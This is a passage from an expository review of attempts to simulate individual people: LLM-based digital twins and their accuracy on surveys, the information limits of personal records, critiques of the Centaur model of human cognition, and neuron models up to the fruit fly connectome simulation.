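| The same, with a fine-tuned open-weight model | 75.2 | 0.95 |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5 | 1 |

The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews didn't help with predictions on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with demographic details alone. Predicting the average choice for everybody also gave 0.28. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

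### Larger tests and lower correlations

Other researchers could not at first check these results on the same people because the interviews were private. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore published a dataset in *Twin-2K-500*, with 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. Answering took each person nearly two and a half hours on average. The models received most of these answers and had to predict the rest, which came from 16 well-known experiments and a pricing study.

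The models scored 71.72 per cent, compared with 59.17 per cent for random guessing and 81.72 per cent for the participants' retest. The models therefore covered a little more than half of the distance between guessing and the participants' own consistency. Dividing by the retest accuracy gives the models a normalised accuracy of 0.88, higher than the 0.85 from the interviews. But the scoring gave partial credit for near misses, and random guessing gets 0.72 after the same division.

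Many of the same researchers then invited these participants back for a much harder test. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. The participants and their models answered the same questions.

| What the model received | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Average correlation across people |
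|---|---|---|
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A correlation of 0.197 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. The extra personal information helped the models rank people slightly better, but barely changed how close their answers were to the participants' own. The models' answers also varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

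### Why the results differ

Park and colleagues found high correlations when they compared a model with its person across many questions, whereas Peng and colleagues compared people on one question at a time. Suppose Ann rates holidays 7 out of 7, taxes 3 and traffic jams 1, while Ben rates them 6, 4 and 2. A model that predicts 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5 for both of them is never off by more than half a point, and its correlation across questions is above 0.99 for each, but its predictions can't show which of them likes holidays more.

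The choice of baseline also matters. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed four datasets, including both of the Twin-2K-500 studies, and compared the language models with a simple rule that predicts the average human answer to each question for everybody. The rule did better in all four. On the original Twin-2K-500 test it reached 92.6 per cent of retest accuracy, while the personal models reached 89.0 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the rule needs other people's answers to the same question, which a researcher asking something new won't have. But it shows that a score near 90 per cent is possible without knowing anything about the individual.

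Park and colleagues' models did better than that. When a model was given only demographic details, its answers matched the person's 61 per cent of the time and those of a model given no information about the person 75 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent. The models given those answers therefore contained real information about individuals, at least for the kinds of questions in the General Social Survey.

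The kind of question probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built models of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Like Peng and colleagues, they compared people on each question, and their best correlation was 0.59. Household surveys ask about work, family and possessions, and one such answer often implies another. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500, where the models recovered far more of people's individual views on ten policy questions than on 29 other questions. Personal models seem to do well when a person's record covers topics closely related to the question. When it doesn't, as in the economic games and most of the 19 new studies, they give answers typical of people in general.

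This tendency is easy to miss in an experiment. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of the Twin-2K-500 experiments. In one, people took more risks when a choice was described in terms of losses than in terms of gains. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among the participants and 0.94 among their models, a fairly good match. But among people who had read the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and the model's was 0.003. The median across the experiments was 0.028. With a correlation that low, the correction method that combines simulated answers with real ones would improve the precision of a 200-person sample by less than adding one more person would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where low average errors often came from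 predictions close to the population average.

### How much a record can reveal

Better models might close the gap, unless the records contain too little information. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an information bottleneck, with the diary as their example, and credit the argument to Sandberg. It rests on the fact that a record of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities.

Linguists estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. The human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 170 trillion synapses, and a synapse with 16 distinguishable strengths would store 4 bits.

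| Source | Assumptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 500 questions with five options each | 1,200 |
| Interview | Two hours of uninterrupted speech | 280,000 |
| Lifetime of speech | Two hours a day for 70 years | 7 billion |
| Synapses | 170 trillion at 4 bits each | 680 trillion |

These are rough figures. At an ordinary speaking rate, the interview transcripts probably hold closer to 100,000 bits than 280,000. The synapse figure covers only the strengths of the connections, not which cells they join. Schons gives a range of 1 to 100 kilobytes for a modelled neuron and its synapses, or at least 690 trillion bits for 86 billion neurons. By either estimate, the synapses hold roughly 100,000 times as much as a lifetime of speech, so the assumptions could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion.

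In symbols, let B be the state of the brain, R the record, and H the uncertainty about something in bits. Then

H(B | R) ≥ H(B) − H(R)

The left side is the uncertainty about the brain that remains after someone has studied the record. No method of analysis can make it smaller than the right side.

The usual reply is that H(B) is much smaller than 680 trillion bits. It would be that large only if every synapse varied independently of all the others, but people share a species and often a language and a culture. A model trained on the words of millions of people already contains much of what this woman has in common with them, and needs only what makes her different. Prior knowledge can save a great deal: 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one person out of eight billion for someone who already has a file on each. Much of the detail in her synapses may also have no effect on anything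 she says or does. If S is what the model already knows about people, and D is the part of the brain's state that affects the behaviour of interest, the limit becomes

H(D | S, R) ≥ H(D | S) − H(R)

The dispute is then about the size of H(D | S), which nobody has measured.

Some results suggest that a model can imitate a person nearly as well with a little information about them as with a lot. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Models that received survey answers did about as well as models that received interviews, although the survey answers can hold fewer than 500 bits. Peng and colleagues replaced 128,000 characters of personal data with a summary a tenth as long and got very similar results. But a model might also ignore extra information because it can't use it, and in that case these results are weak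 evidence of how much information a person's behaviour depends on.

Ahn and colleagues provide evidence that people's differences are more numerous than the reply assumes. People in the Twin-2K-500 dataset answered some questions twice, which let Ahn and colleagues separate lasting differences from passing ones. They found that 61.2 per cent of the variation around the average answers was stable. Only 6.4 percentage points came from people who tend to give higher or lower answers in general. The other 54.8 points were specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question, which carries only two or three bits of information, recovered 58 per cent of it.

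The language model failed partly because it didn't use all the information in the personal records. An ordinary statistical formula fitted to the same records, along with other people's answers to each question, predicted 15.35 per cent of the variation, compared with the language model's 5.28 per cent. But even the formula left most of the stable differences unexplained, so the records were probably missing a good deal too.

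A person might have a million independent quirks of this kind, which would take two million bits to describe at two bits each. That is more than an interview can hold but far less than a lifetime of speech, so the bottleneck need not prevent someone from modelling a person's tastes and opinions. Memories of particular events are harder to recover. Knowing what other people are like reveals almost nothing about what happened to one woman on one afternoon, and a model can't learn it from her words if she never spoke or wrote about it. How much synaptic detail matters to behaviour therefore depends partly on what questions the simulation will be asked.

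### Reconstructing a person from records

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that a superintelligence might reconstruct a dead person from brain scans, genetic material, audio and video recordings, writings and the testimony of people who knew them. His proposal goes further than a personal model, because the superintelligence would work backwards from these records to a system organised like the original brain, and then run it. He relied on the same reply to the bottleneck, that the known structure of human beings limits what could have produced the records.

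Brain scans and genetic material would add information that speech lacks, and recordings of brain activity could add more. But the superintelligence could only choose among the brains that fit the evidence. It might choose one with the right temper, vocabulary and opinions and still have to make up much of the person's childhood. Such reconstruction is entirely speculative, and the survey results above come from systems that don't attempt it.

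### Where personal models break

A personal model may invent memories, as the diary model would. Multiple-choice tests are unlikely to reveal this because the model must choose an answer whether or not it has the relevant information. A related error is easier to measure. Toubia and colleagues asked people how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8 per cent of the personal models gave the correct answer, 54, whether or not the person would have known it. Peng and colleagues found that the models' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to the answers of the people they represented.

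Novel situations cause trouble for similar reasons. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The personal models showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a new version, probably because the classic result is in their training data. In another of the Twin-2K-500 experiments, about 45 per cent of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried its own risk, but only 4 per cent of their models did.

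Fine-tuning doesn't reliably solve this. It improved accuracy in Park and colleagues' study, where the training included participants' answers to the same kinds of questions. But a model that Ahn and colleagues tested explained 7.57 per cent of the individual variation in the studies used for its training and only 0.73 per cent in new ones.

Personal models also adapt poorly to change over time. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used surveys from successive stages of the COVID-19 pandemic and gave the models the date, the state of the pandemic or the news. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely changed how accurately they predicted people's answers. One model's accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 77.0 per cent under every condition. Researchers apparently can't update an old personal model just by giving it information about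 what has happened since.

The usual tests wouldn't detect this weakness, because the retests came only two to four weeks after the original answers. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes a person's present traits and memories from how events change them. A single interview can record a good deal about the woman's present views, but it gives much less evidence about how losing her job would change them, and most of that evidence comes from her own account of her past. Surveys that follow the same people for years could help, if developers trained and tested models on the changes in people's answers.

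### What would count as success

At a minimum, a personal model should predict someone's answers better than the average answer does, and better than a model given only the person's demographic details. It should do so on unfamiliar questions and months after the interview. When asked about an event missing from its record, it should answer "I don't know", unless the person's other memories make the answer clear.

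Brunet proposes using human judges to test a model that has to hold a conversation. A judge talks to the person and the model and tries to tell which is which. If the judge is right a fraction a of the time, the judge's advantage is |2a − 1|, and the model's score is 1 minus that advantage. The model gets a perfect score of 1 if the judge can only guess and is right half the time, and 0.5 if the judge is right 75 per cent of the time. The formula uses the absolute value because a judge who is always wrong has also found a difference.

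The score depends on who the judge is and how long the conversation lasts. A model that fools a stranger for ten minutes might not fool a colleague, and a spouse who could question it for months would be even harder to fool. Brunet has not yet run these experiments but expects current models to do best with strangers and short conversations.

Brunet's standard for the answers resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's noise standard for emulations. The model should match the range of answers the person might have given and how likely each one was, much as a climate model gets the frequency of storms right without predicting the weather on a certain date. But researchers see only one or two answers from each person. They can ask someone the same question again, but the person may remember the first answer, so the second isn't a fresh sample from that range.

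## Explaining how people think

A pollster can use a model that predicts people's answers without knowing how people arrive at them. Psychologists want to understand that process, and accurate predictions may not reveal it, because different mental processes can produce the same choices.

### Two learning rules, one set of choices

Psychologists often study learning with the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two rockets, which takes her to a blue or a red planet. She then picks one of two aliens there, who may give her treasure. The example below is simplified to have only one alien on each planet.

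The player could keep a value Q for each rocket and adjust it after every flight:

Q(rocket) ← Q(rocket) + α[r − Q(rocket)]

The reward r is 1 for treasure and 0 for nothing, and the learning rate α sets how far one result moves the value. Psychologists call this model-free learning, because the player needs no model of where the rockets go. A model-based learner applies the same update to the value V of each planet. She then works out what a rocket is worth from T, the probability that it will reach each planet:

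Q(rocket) = Σ T(rocket, planet) V(planet)

If rocket A always flies to the blue planet and rocket B always flies to the red one, each rocket has the same value as its planet. The two rules then give the same values after every flight and lead to the same choices, so no amount of data from this version could distinguish them.

In the real task, each rocket flies to its usual planet only 70 per cent of the time. Suppose all the values start at 0.5 and α is 0.5. The player takes rocket A, lands unexpectedly on the red planet and finds treasure.

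| Rule | Value of rocket A | Value of rocket B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.75 | 0.5 | A |
| Model-based | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675 | B |

The model-free learner repeats the choice that led to a reward. The model-based learner switches, because rocket B is the better way back to the red planet. Someone could have predicted this choice from the player's rule, but not from only a record of her choices in the first version.

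### How Centaur works

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict people's choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. Many of the experiments test how people learn which option pays best, and others test memory or planning. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as an English transcript that included the instructions, what the participant saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next.

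They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To avoid adjusting all of them, they used low-rank adapters. A layer of the language model multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers, W. An adapter leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, multiplied by a constant s:

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. L₁ has only 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows, so together they hold 128,000. In total, the adapters added 0.15 per cent to the model's parameters. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. The researchers scored the model only on the participants' responses, so it learned to predict what people choose rather than how psychologists word their instructions. They called the result Centaur.

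### How well it predicts

The researchers scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.693. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the number of possible answers varies.

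| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of rockets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Learning task with three options, a number absent from the training data | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

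The first test used data from the tenth of participants the researchers had kept back. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, usually by a small margin. Its score of 0.44 means it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the scores, was 0.18 against the specialised models and 0.20 against Llama. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, but the differences were statistically clear because the test covered almost a million choices.

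The comparison also put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Each used one set of parameters for everybody, but psychologists normally fit such models to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

### The comparison with brain scans

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices had made Centaur's internal activity more like a brain's. They used scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's internal activity, then tested it on scans not used for the fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured activity peaked at about 0.37. Centaur did better than Llama at every layer of the network. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand.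 Participants pressed buttons with that hand, so this result may only reflect Centaur's ability to predict their choices.

In a second test, five people read 1,000 sentences in a scanner. Fine-tuning improved the correlation by 0.007 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the improvement was not significant at any single layer. This is very weak evidence that Centaur became more brainlike outside the kinds of task it had learned.

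### Does Centaur use the task or only the earlier choices?

When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes the participant's earlier choices. People often repeat themselves or alternate, so a model could predict them fairly well without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that it could beat specialised models even with no task in its input, and did poorly on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

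In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the transcripts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still beat them on two. Its scores were always worse than with the original transcripts, so it did use some of the missing information. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions.

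The result of the test with the instruction to output J is weaker evidence than it seems. The rest of the transcript showed that the participant was clearly not following that instruction, so a good predictor of that person's next choice would ignore it too. The result from the transcript with only the choices is harder to dismiss, because that transcript contained no task to understand.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed information:

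R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing.

| What the model received | Share of the advantage that survived (R) |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −0.26 |

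The models barely needed the instructions, but they did need information about what participants saw and the results participants got. A negative R means a model did worse than guessing. Missing information alone shouldn't cause that, so the unfamiliar format probably also worsened the models' predictions, and the table may exaggerate how much they normally rely on the missing details. Even so, a model that used only earlier choices would not have done so badly in the last row. Past choices are probably enough in some tasks, including some that Liu and Ding tested, but not in most.

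Binz and colleagues did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* But their later work provides evidence against the suggestion that Centaur merely overfitted its training data. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger dataset with 208,021 participants. Centaur again predicted people better than Llama did on Psych-201 tasks that were absent from Centaur's training, with an effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10).

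### Making choices without a person to follow

A model can also predict each choice well but behave quite unlike a person when it makes all the choices itself. For example, a person choosing between two slot machines whose payoffs swap after trial 50 might play the first machine for 55 trials and the second for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts the same choice as last time would be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the rule made the choices itself, it would never switch from the first machine to the second.

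Namazova and colleagues found this kind of failure in Centaur. On a slot-machine task like this one, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but in its own play it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own play looked more realistic. The researchers had no human data for this version, so they compared the models with a conventional learning formula. They did have human data for the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur's own choices didn't show that pattern.

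Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same horizon task. Playing by itself, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. The two teams measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better option as the trials ran out, and a model can match people's average score even if its choices don't change over the trials as theirs do.

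### A model without human limits

Other critics, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur would not explain human thought even if it behaved realistically. They add that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can make it behave very implausibly. For example, people can hold only a few items in mind at once, which affects how they plan, what they forget and which shortcuts they take. A model without that limit is missing a cause of human behaviour.

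In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add that a theory of the mind must rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes. Researchers could probably train a model like Centaur to predict such behaviour as readily as real human behaviour. Binz and colleagues did show that Centaur predicts artificial players with only 35 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for people. But Centaur learned from human data, so this result doesn't show that the method couldn't learn to predict other kinds of behaviour.

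Centaur does offer some information about reaction times. People usually take longer over choices that are harder to predict, a regularity called Hick's law. Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to estimate response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 77 per cent for one based on the specialised models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues reply in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that this uncertainty is calculated entirely from Centaur's choice probabilities. It therefore provides no separate evidence about how long any mental step takes.

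Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. Orr and colleagues think this step is impossible without mechanisms that psychologists can state in cognitive terms. They think Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

### The LAPITHS tests

LAPITHS is a framework for judging whether an AI system's performance is evidence of humanlike thinking. Da Pelo and colleagues used it to compare Centaur with the standard account of how people do the two-step task. They looked for four features: updating values after each reward, calculating a rocket's value from the planets it may reach, keeping information in memory until the outcome, and having a limited memory. They judged that Centaur had only the third. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.17 for mechanism, 0.37 for range of abilities and 0.96 for matching behaviour. Its overall score was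 0.42, with mechanism given half the weight.

The mechanism score is open to dispute. Centaur's parameters stay fixed during the task, but its internal activity changes as the transcript grows and could include a process that updates values. Researchers would have to examine that activity to find out.

Da Pelo and colleagues also gave the task to five general-purpose language models, which scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). However, these models had access to information about which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which the participants could not have known. When the researchers removed this information, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 for guessing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that general-purpose models can match Centaur on equal terms.

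For the brain-scan test, the researchers asked language models to write down the activity of 14 brain regions at each decision. The answers correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. But the prompt included an example of typical activity, and some regions may be more active than others throughout the task. A model could get a high correlation by copying the example every time, without predicting how activity changes between decisions. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and say their figures are not comparable with Centaur's 0.37. Their result is a good reason to distrust high correlations across brain regions, but it doesn't show that Centaur's correlation arose in the same way.

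### What cognitive fidelity would require

Cognitive fidelity is the degree to which a model reaches its choices through the same mental steps as a person. It requires the right memories, values and rules for changing them, but not a model of neurons. Psychologists can look for it in a model's errors, its limits and its response to interventions.

In the two-step task, people often return to a rocket that gave a reward by luck, even when the other rocket would be the better choice. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur reproduced this tendency when it played alone. Some of its runs looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, much as people's do. This is among the best evidence for Centaur's fidelity. Training a language model to be a helpful assistant tends to reduce this kind of realism. In the Psych-201 study, models trained to follow instructions or to reason predicted people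 slightly less well than the models they came from, with effect sizes of 0.11 and 0.14. Reasoning tasks were among the worst affected, perhaps because the training teaches models to answer correctly where people make mistakes.

Matching human limits is a harder test for a model. People can keep only about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur can consult a transcript of some 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers could use an intervention to test whether this difference matters. When people have to remember something else during the two-step task, they plan less and rely more on repeating rewarded choices. A model with a humanlike memory should change in the same way when its memory is filled. Centaur might learn to imitate this change from transcripts of such experiments, so a fair test would use an intervention that its training data did not include.

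Researchers can also change a model's internal values, as with the turnstile's counter. If they find the number that represents the red planet's value and raise it, the model should become more likely to choose rocket B. If they can't find such a number, they have little reason to think the model uses the model-based rule, however well it predicts.

### Using predictions to improve theories

Psychologists can use a predictive model to estimate how much a theory has left to explain, even if the model itself explains nothing. On the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, guessing scores 0.693, the specialised model 0.61 and Centaur 0.51 (lower is better). The specialised model therefore achieves about 45 per cent of Centaur's improvement over guessing. Some of the remaining 55 per cent may come from people's habits of repeating or alternating choices, which a theory of planning need not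 explain.

Oh and Gobet recommend using Centaur-like models to estimate how predictable people are. A model with 0.6 billion parameters can do this as well as one with 70 billion if the experiments resemble those in the training data. On unfamiliar experiments, the small models did much worse than the larger ones, so a poor prediction there might mean only that the model was too small.

Psychologists can also look at the particular choices that a theory misses. Binz and colleagues did this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether four experts of differing reliability liked each one. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text, suggested that people pick the product that more experts like and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original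 study, but not as well as Centaur did. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had picked the less popular product because a better expert liked it. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend of two scores, a simple count of the experts who like a product and a count that gives better experts more weight. For example, the best and worst of four experts might like product A, while all but the best like product B. The simple count gives A 2 and B 3. Weighting the experts 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, from best to worst, gives A 1.125 and B 0.875. If the weighted score makes up 90 per cent of the blend and the simple count 10 per cent, A wins by 1.21 to 1.09.

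The blended formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can see how it works. The researchers used Centaur to work out where to look, but they had to come up with the explanation themselves. They tested the formula on the same participants whose choices they had used to develop it, so a new experiment would provide stronger evidence.

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, have since tried to build an explanatory model that covers as many experiments as Centaur. Their model, CORE, combines established ideas about memory and learning. It reads a transcript as a series of speech sounds and stores associations between cues and information in a stack of memories. In simplified form, each memory H changes as follows:

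new H = aH + b(x − aHk)kᵀ

The input is x, the cue is k, and aHk is the memory's prediction after some forgetting, which a controls. CORE stores only the part of the input it failed to predict, at learning rate b. The model-free rule for rockets also changes a value in proportion to the error.

CORE has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur but predicted choices better in 47 of 62 studies. Some of this advantage may come from its training data, since CORE learned from Psych-201 and Centaur from the smaller Psych-101. When CORE made its own choices, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that psychologists had reported, although these effects came from experiments in the dataset used to train it. A version without forgetting reproduced 42, and a version with only one layer of memory reproduced 22. Researchers can therefore test what each part of the model contributes. CORE did worst on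 language and social judgement, probably because people use knowledge from outside the laboratory in those tasks. It also missed the usual sign of model-based planning in one of three two-step experiments.

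## How much neural detail a working brain model needs

Psychologists can explain a choice in terms of memories and values without mentioning neurons. A neurologist predicting the effects of a stroke or a drug needs a more detailed model, because a stroke kills particular cells and a drug binds to particular molecules. The model has to include those cells or molecules, or something that stands in for them, so that researchers can simulate the damage or the drug. Neuroscientists also want brain models so they can find out how a brain produces behaviour.

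For both purposes, the model needs the right internal causes. Suppose neuron B always fires a few milliseconds after neuron A. A might drive B, or a third neuron might drive both, with its signal taking longer to reach B. Models built on either assumption would predict recordings of the healthy brain equally well. But if a stroke destroys A, B will fall silent in the first case and keep firing in the second, so only the model with the right cause will predict what happens to B.

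### Neuron models in rising detail

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that produce spikes. It has no shape, only a voltage, which inputs push up or down and which leaks back towards a resting value. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for every neuron in the Berkeley model of the fruit fly brain:

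dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / τₘ

dg/dt = −g / τₛ

Here v is the voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input from other neurons. The time constant τₘ (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly v returns to rest, and τₛ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly g fades. When v passes −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron. For every synapse between the two, it then raises that neuron's g by 0.275 mV if the synapses are excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if they are inhibitory.

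A spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses therefore adds 27.5 mV to g. Because the input fades so quickly, the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, short of the 7 mV needed to reach the threshold. Two such spikes arriving together would raise it by about 8.7 mV, enough to make the neuron fire.

In this model a neuron fires because a rule tells it to. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model in which the spike results from electrically charged atoms, such as sodium and potassium, flowing through channels in the cell's membrane. Its general form is

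C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V, t)(V − Eₖ)

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the input current. Each type of channel k has a conductance gₖ, which rises as more of the channels open, and pulls the voltage towards its own value Eₖ. Sodium channels open as the voltage rises and push it up further, which starts the spike, and potassium channels then bring it back down. To model a drug that blocks sodium channels, a researcher lowers the sodium conductance.

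Sandberg and Bostrom cite the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of how many features of real firing patterns different neuron models can reproduce. The basic integrate-and-fire model reproduced 3 and the Hodgkin-Huxley model 19. Izhikevich's own simplified model reproduced 21, with about a hundredth of the Hodgkin-Huxley model's computation. However, its variables do not correspond to particular ion channels, so a researcher would not know which one to change to represent a drug's effect, which makes it less useful for medicine than the more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model.

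The equation above treats the whole cell as having one voltage. Real neurons have long branches, and inputs on the same branch can interact before they reach the cell body, so a single neuron can perform some of the computations of a small network. Modellers represent this by dividing the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage, and calculating the currents between neighbours. A common guideline is to make the compartments short enough that neighbouring voltages differ by only about 5 per cent.

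Molecular models also follow the chemicals inside each compartment, including the proteins that strengthen a synapse and the genes a cell switches on. These processes take anywhere from less than a millisecond to weeks.

| Neuron model | What a researcher can change in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Which neurons are present and how strongly they connect | The neuron's shape and its ion channels |
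| Hodgkin-Huxley | How many channels of each type are open | Interactions between inputs on the same branch |
| Several compartments | Where on the cell an input arrives | Most of the chemistry inside the cell |
| Molecular | Receptors, enzymes and genes | Little in principle, but researchers lack most of the measurements it requires |

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, most participants expected human emulation to need a level of detail between networks of spiking neurons and models of the chemicals in each compartment of a neuron. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need to include the states and positions of protein complexes.

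### The worm

Nobody has faithfully emulated the whole roundworm *C. elegans*, even though John White and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons forty years ago, in 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, about ten connectomes of the worm now exist, and models that connect its nervous system to a simulated body reproduce some basic behaviours. The lack of a faithful emulation suggests that a wiring diagram and simple model neurons are not enough.

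When experimenters measured how activity spreads through living worms, the wiring diagram alone did not predict it well. One reason is that the diagram does not record how each neuron responds to its inputs. Another is that neurons also communicate outside the synapses, for example by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which can reach cells that the releasing neuron has no connection to. Recordings that might supply the missing information cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

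The lack of progress may also reflect a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly by asking narrower questions. Their model has 127,400 neurons, with connections from the fly connectome and computer predictions of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a synapse, which they set to 0.275 mV for every synapse.

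The researchers first stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in all 100 simulations. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100, so the response depended on the connectome and not just on having many neurons.

The researchers then compared the model's predictions with experiments on flies. Many of these experiments used optogenetics, which switches genetically altered neurons on or off with light.

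| What the model had to predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Whether ten cell types known to respond to sugar would do so | 10 of 10 |
| Whether each of those ten could trigger feeding | 8 of 10 |
| Whether five of them were necessary for feeding on sugar | 3 of 5 |
| Whether activating each of 106 cell types would extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Whether silencing each of 11 neurons would reduce the response to water | 9 of 11 |

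Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought a group of taste neurons called Ir94e made flies more attracted to food. The model predicted they would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In a test on grooming, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons made 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell, but the model correctly predicted that only the group with 103 would activate it strongly. In the model, the other group also excited three neurons that inhibited the cell, so nobody could have predicted the result just by counting direct connections.

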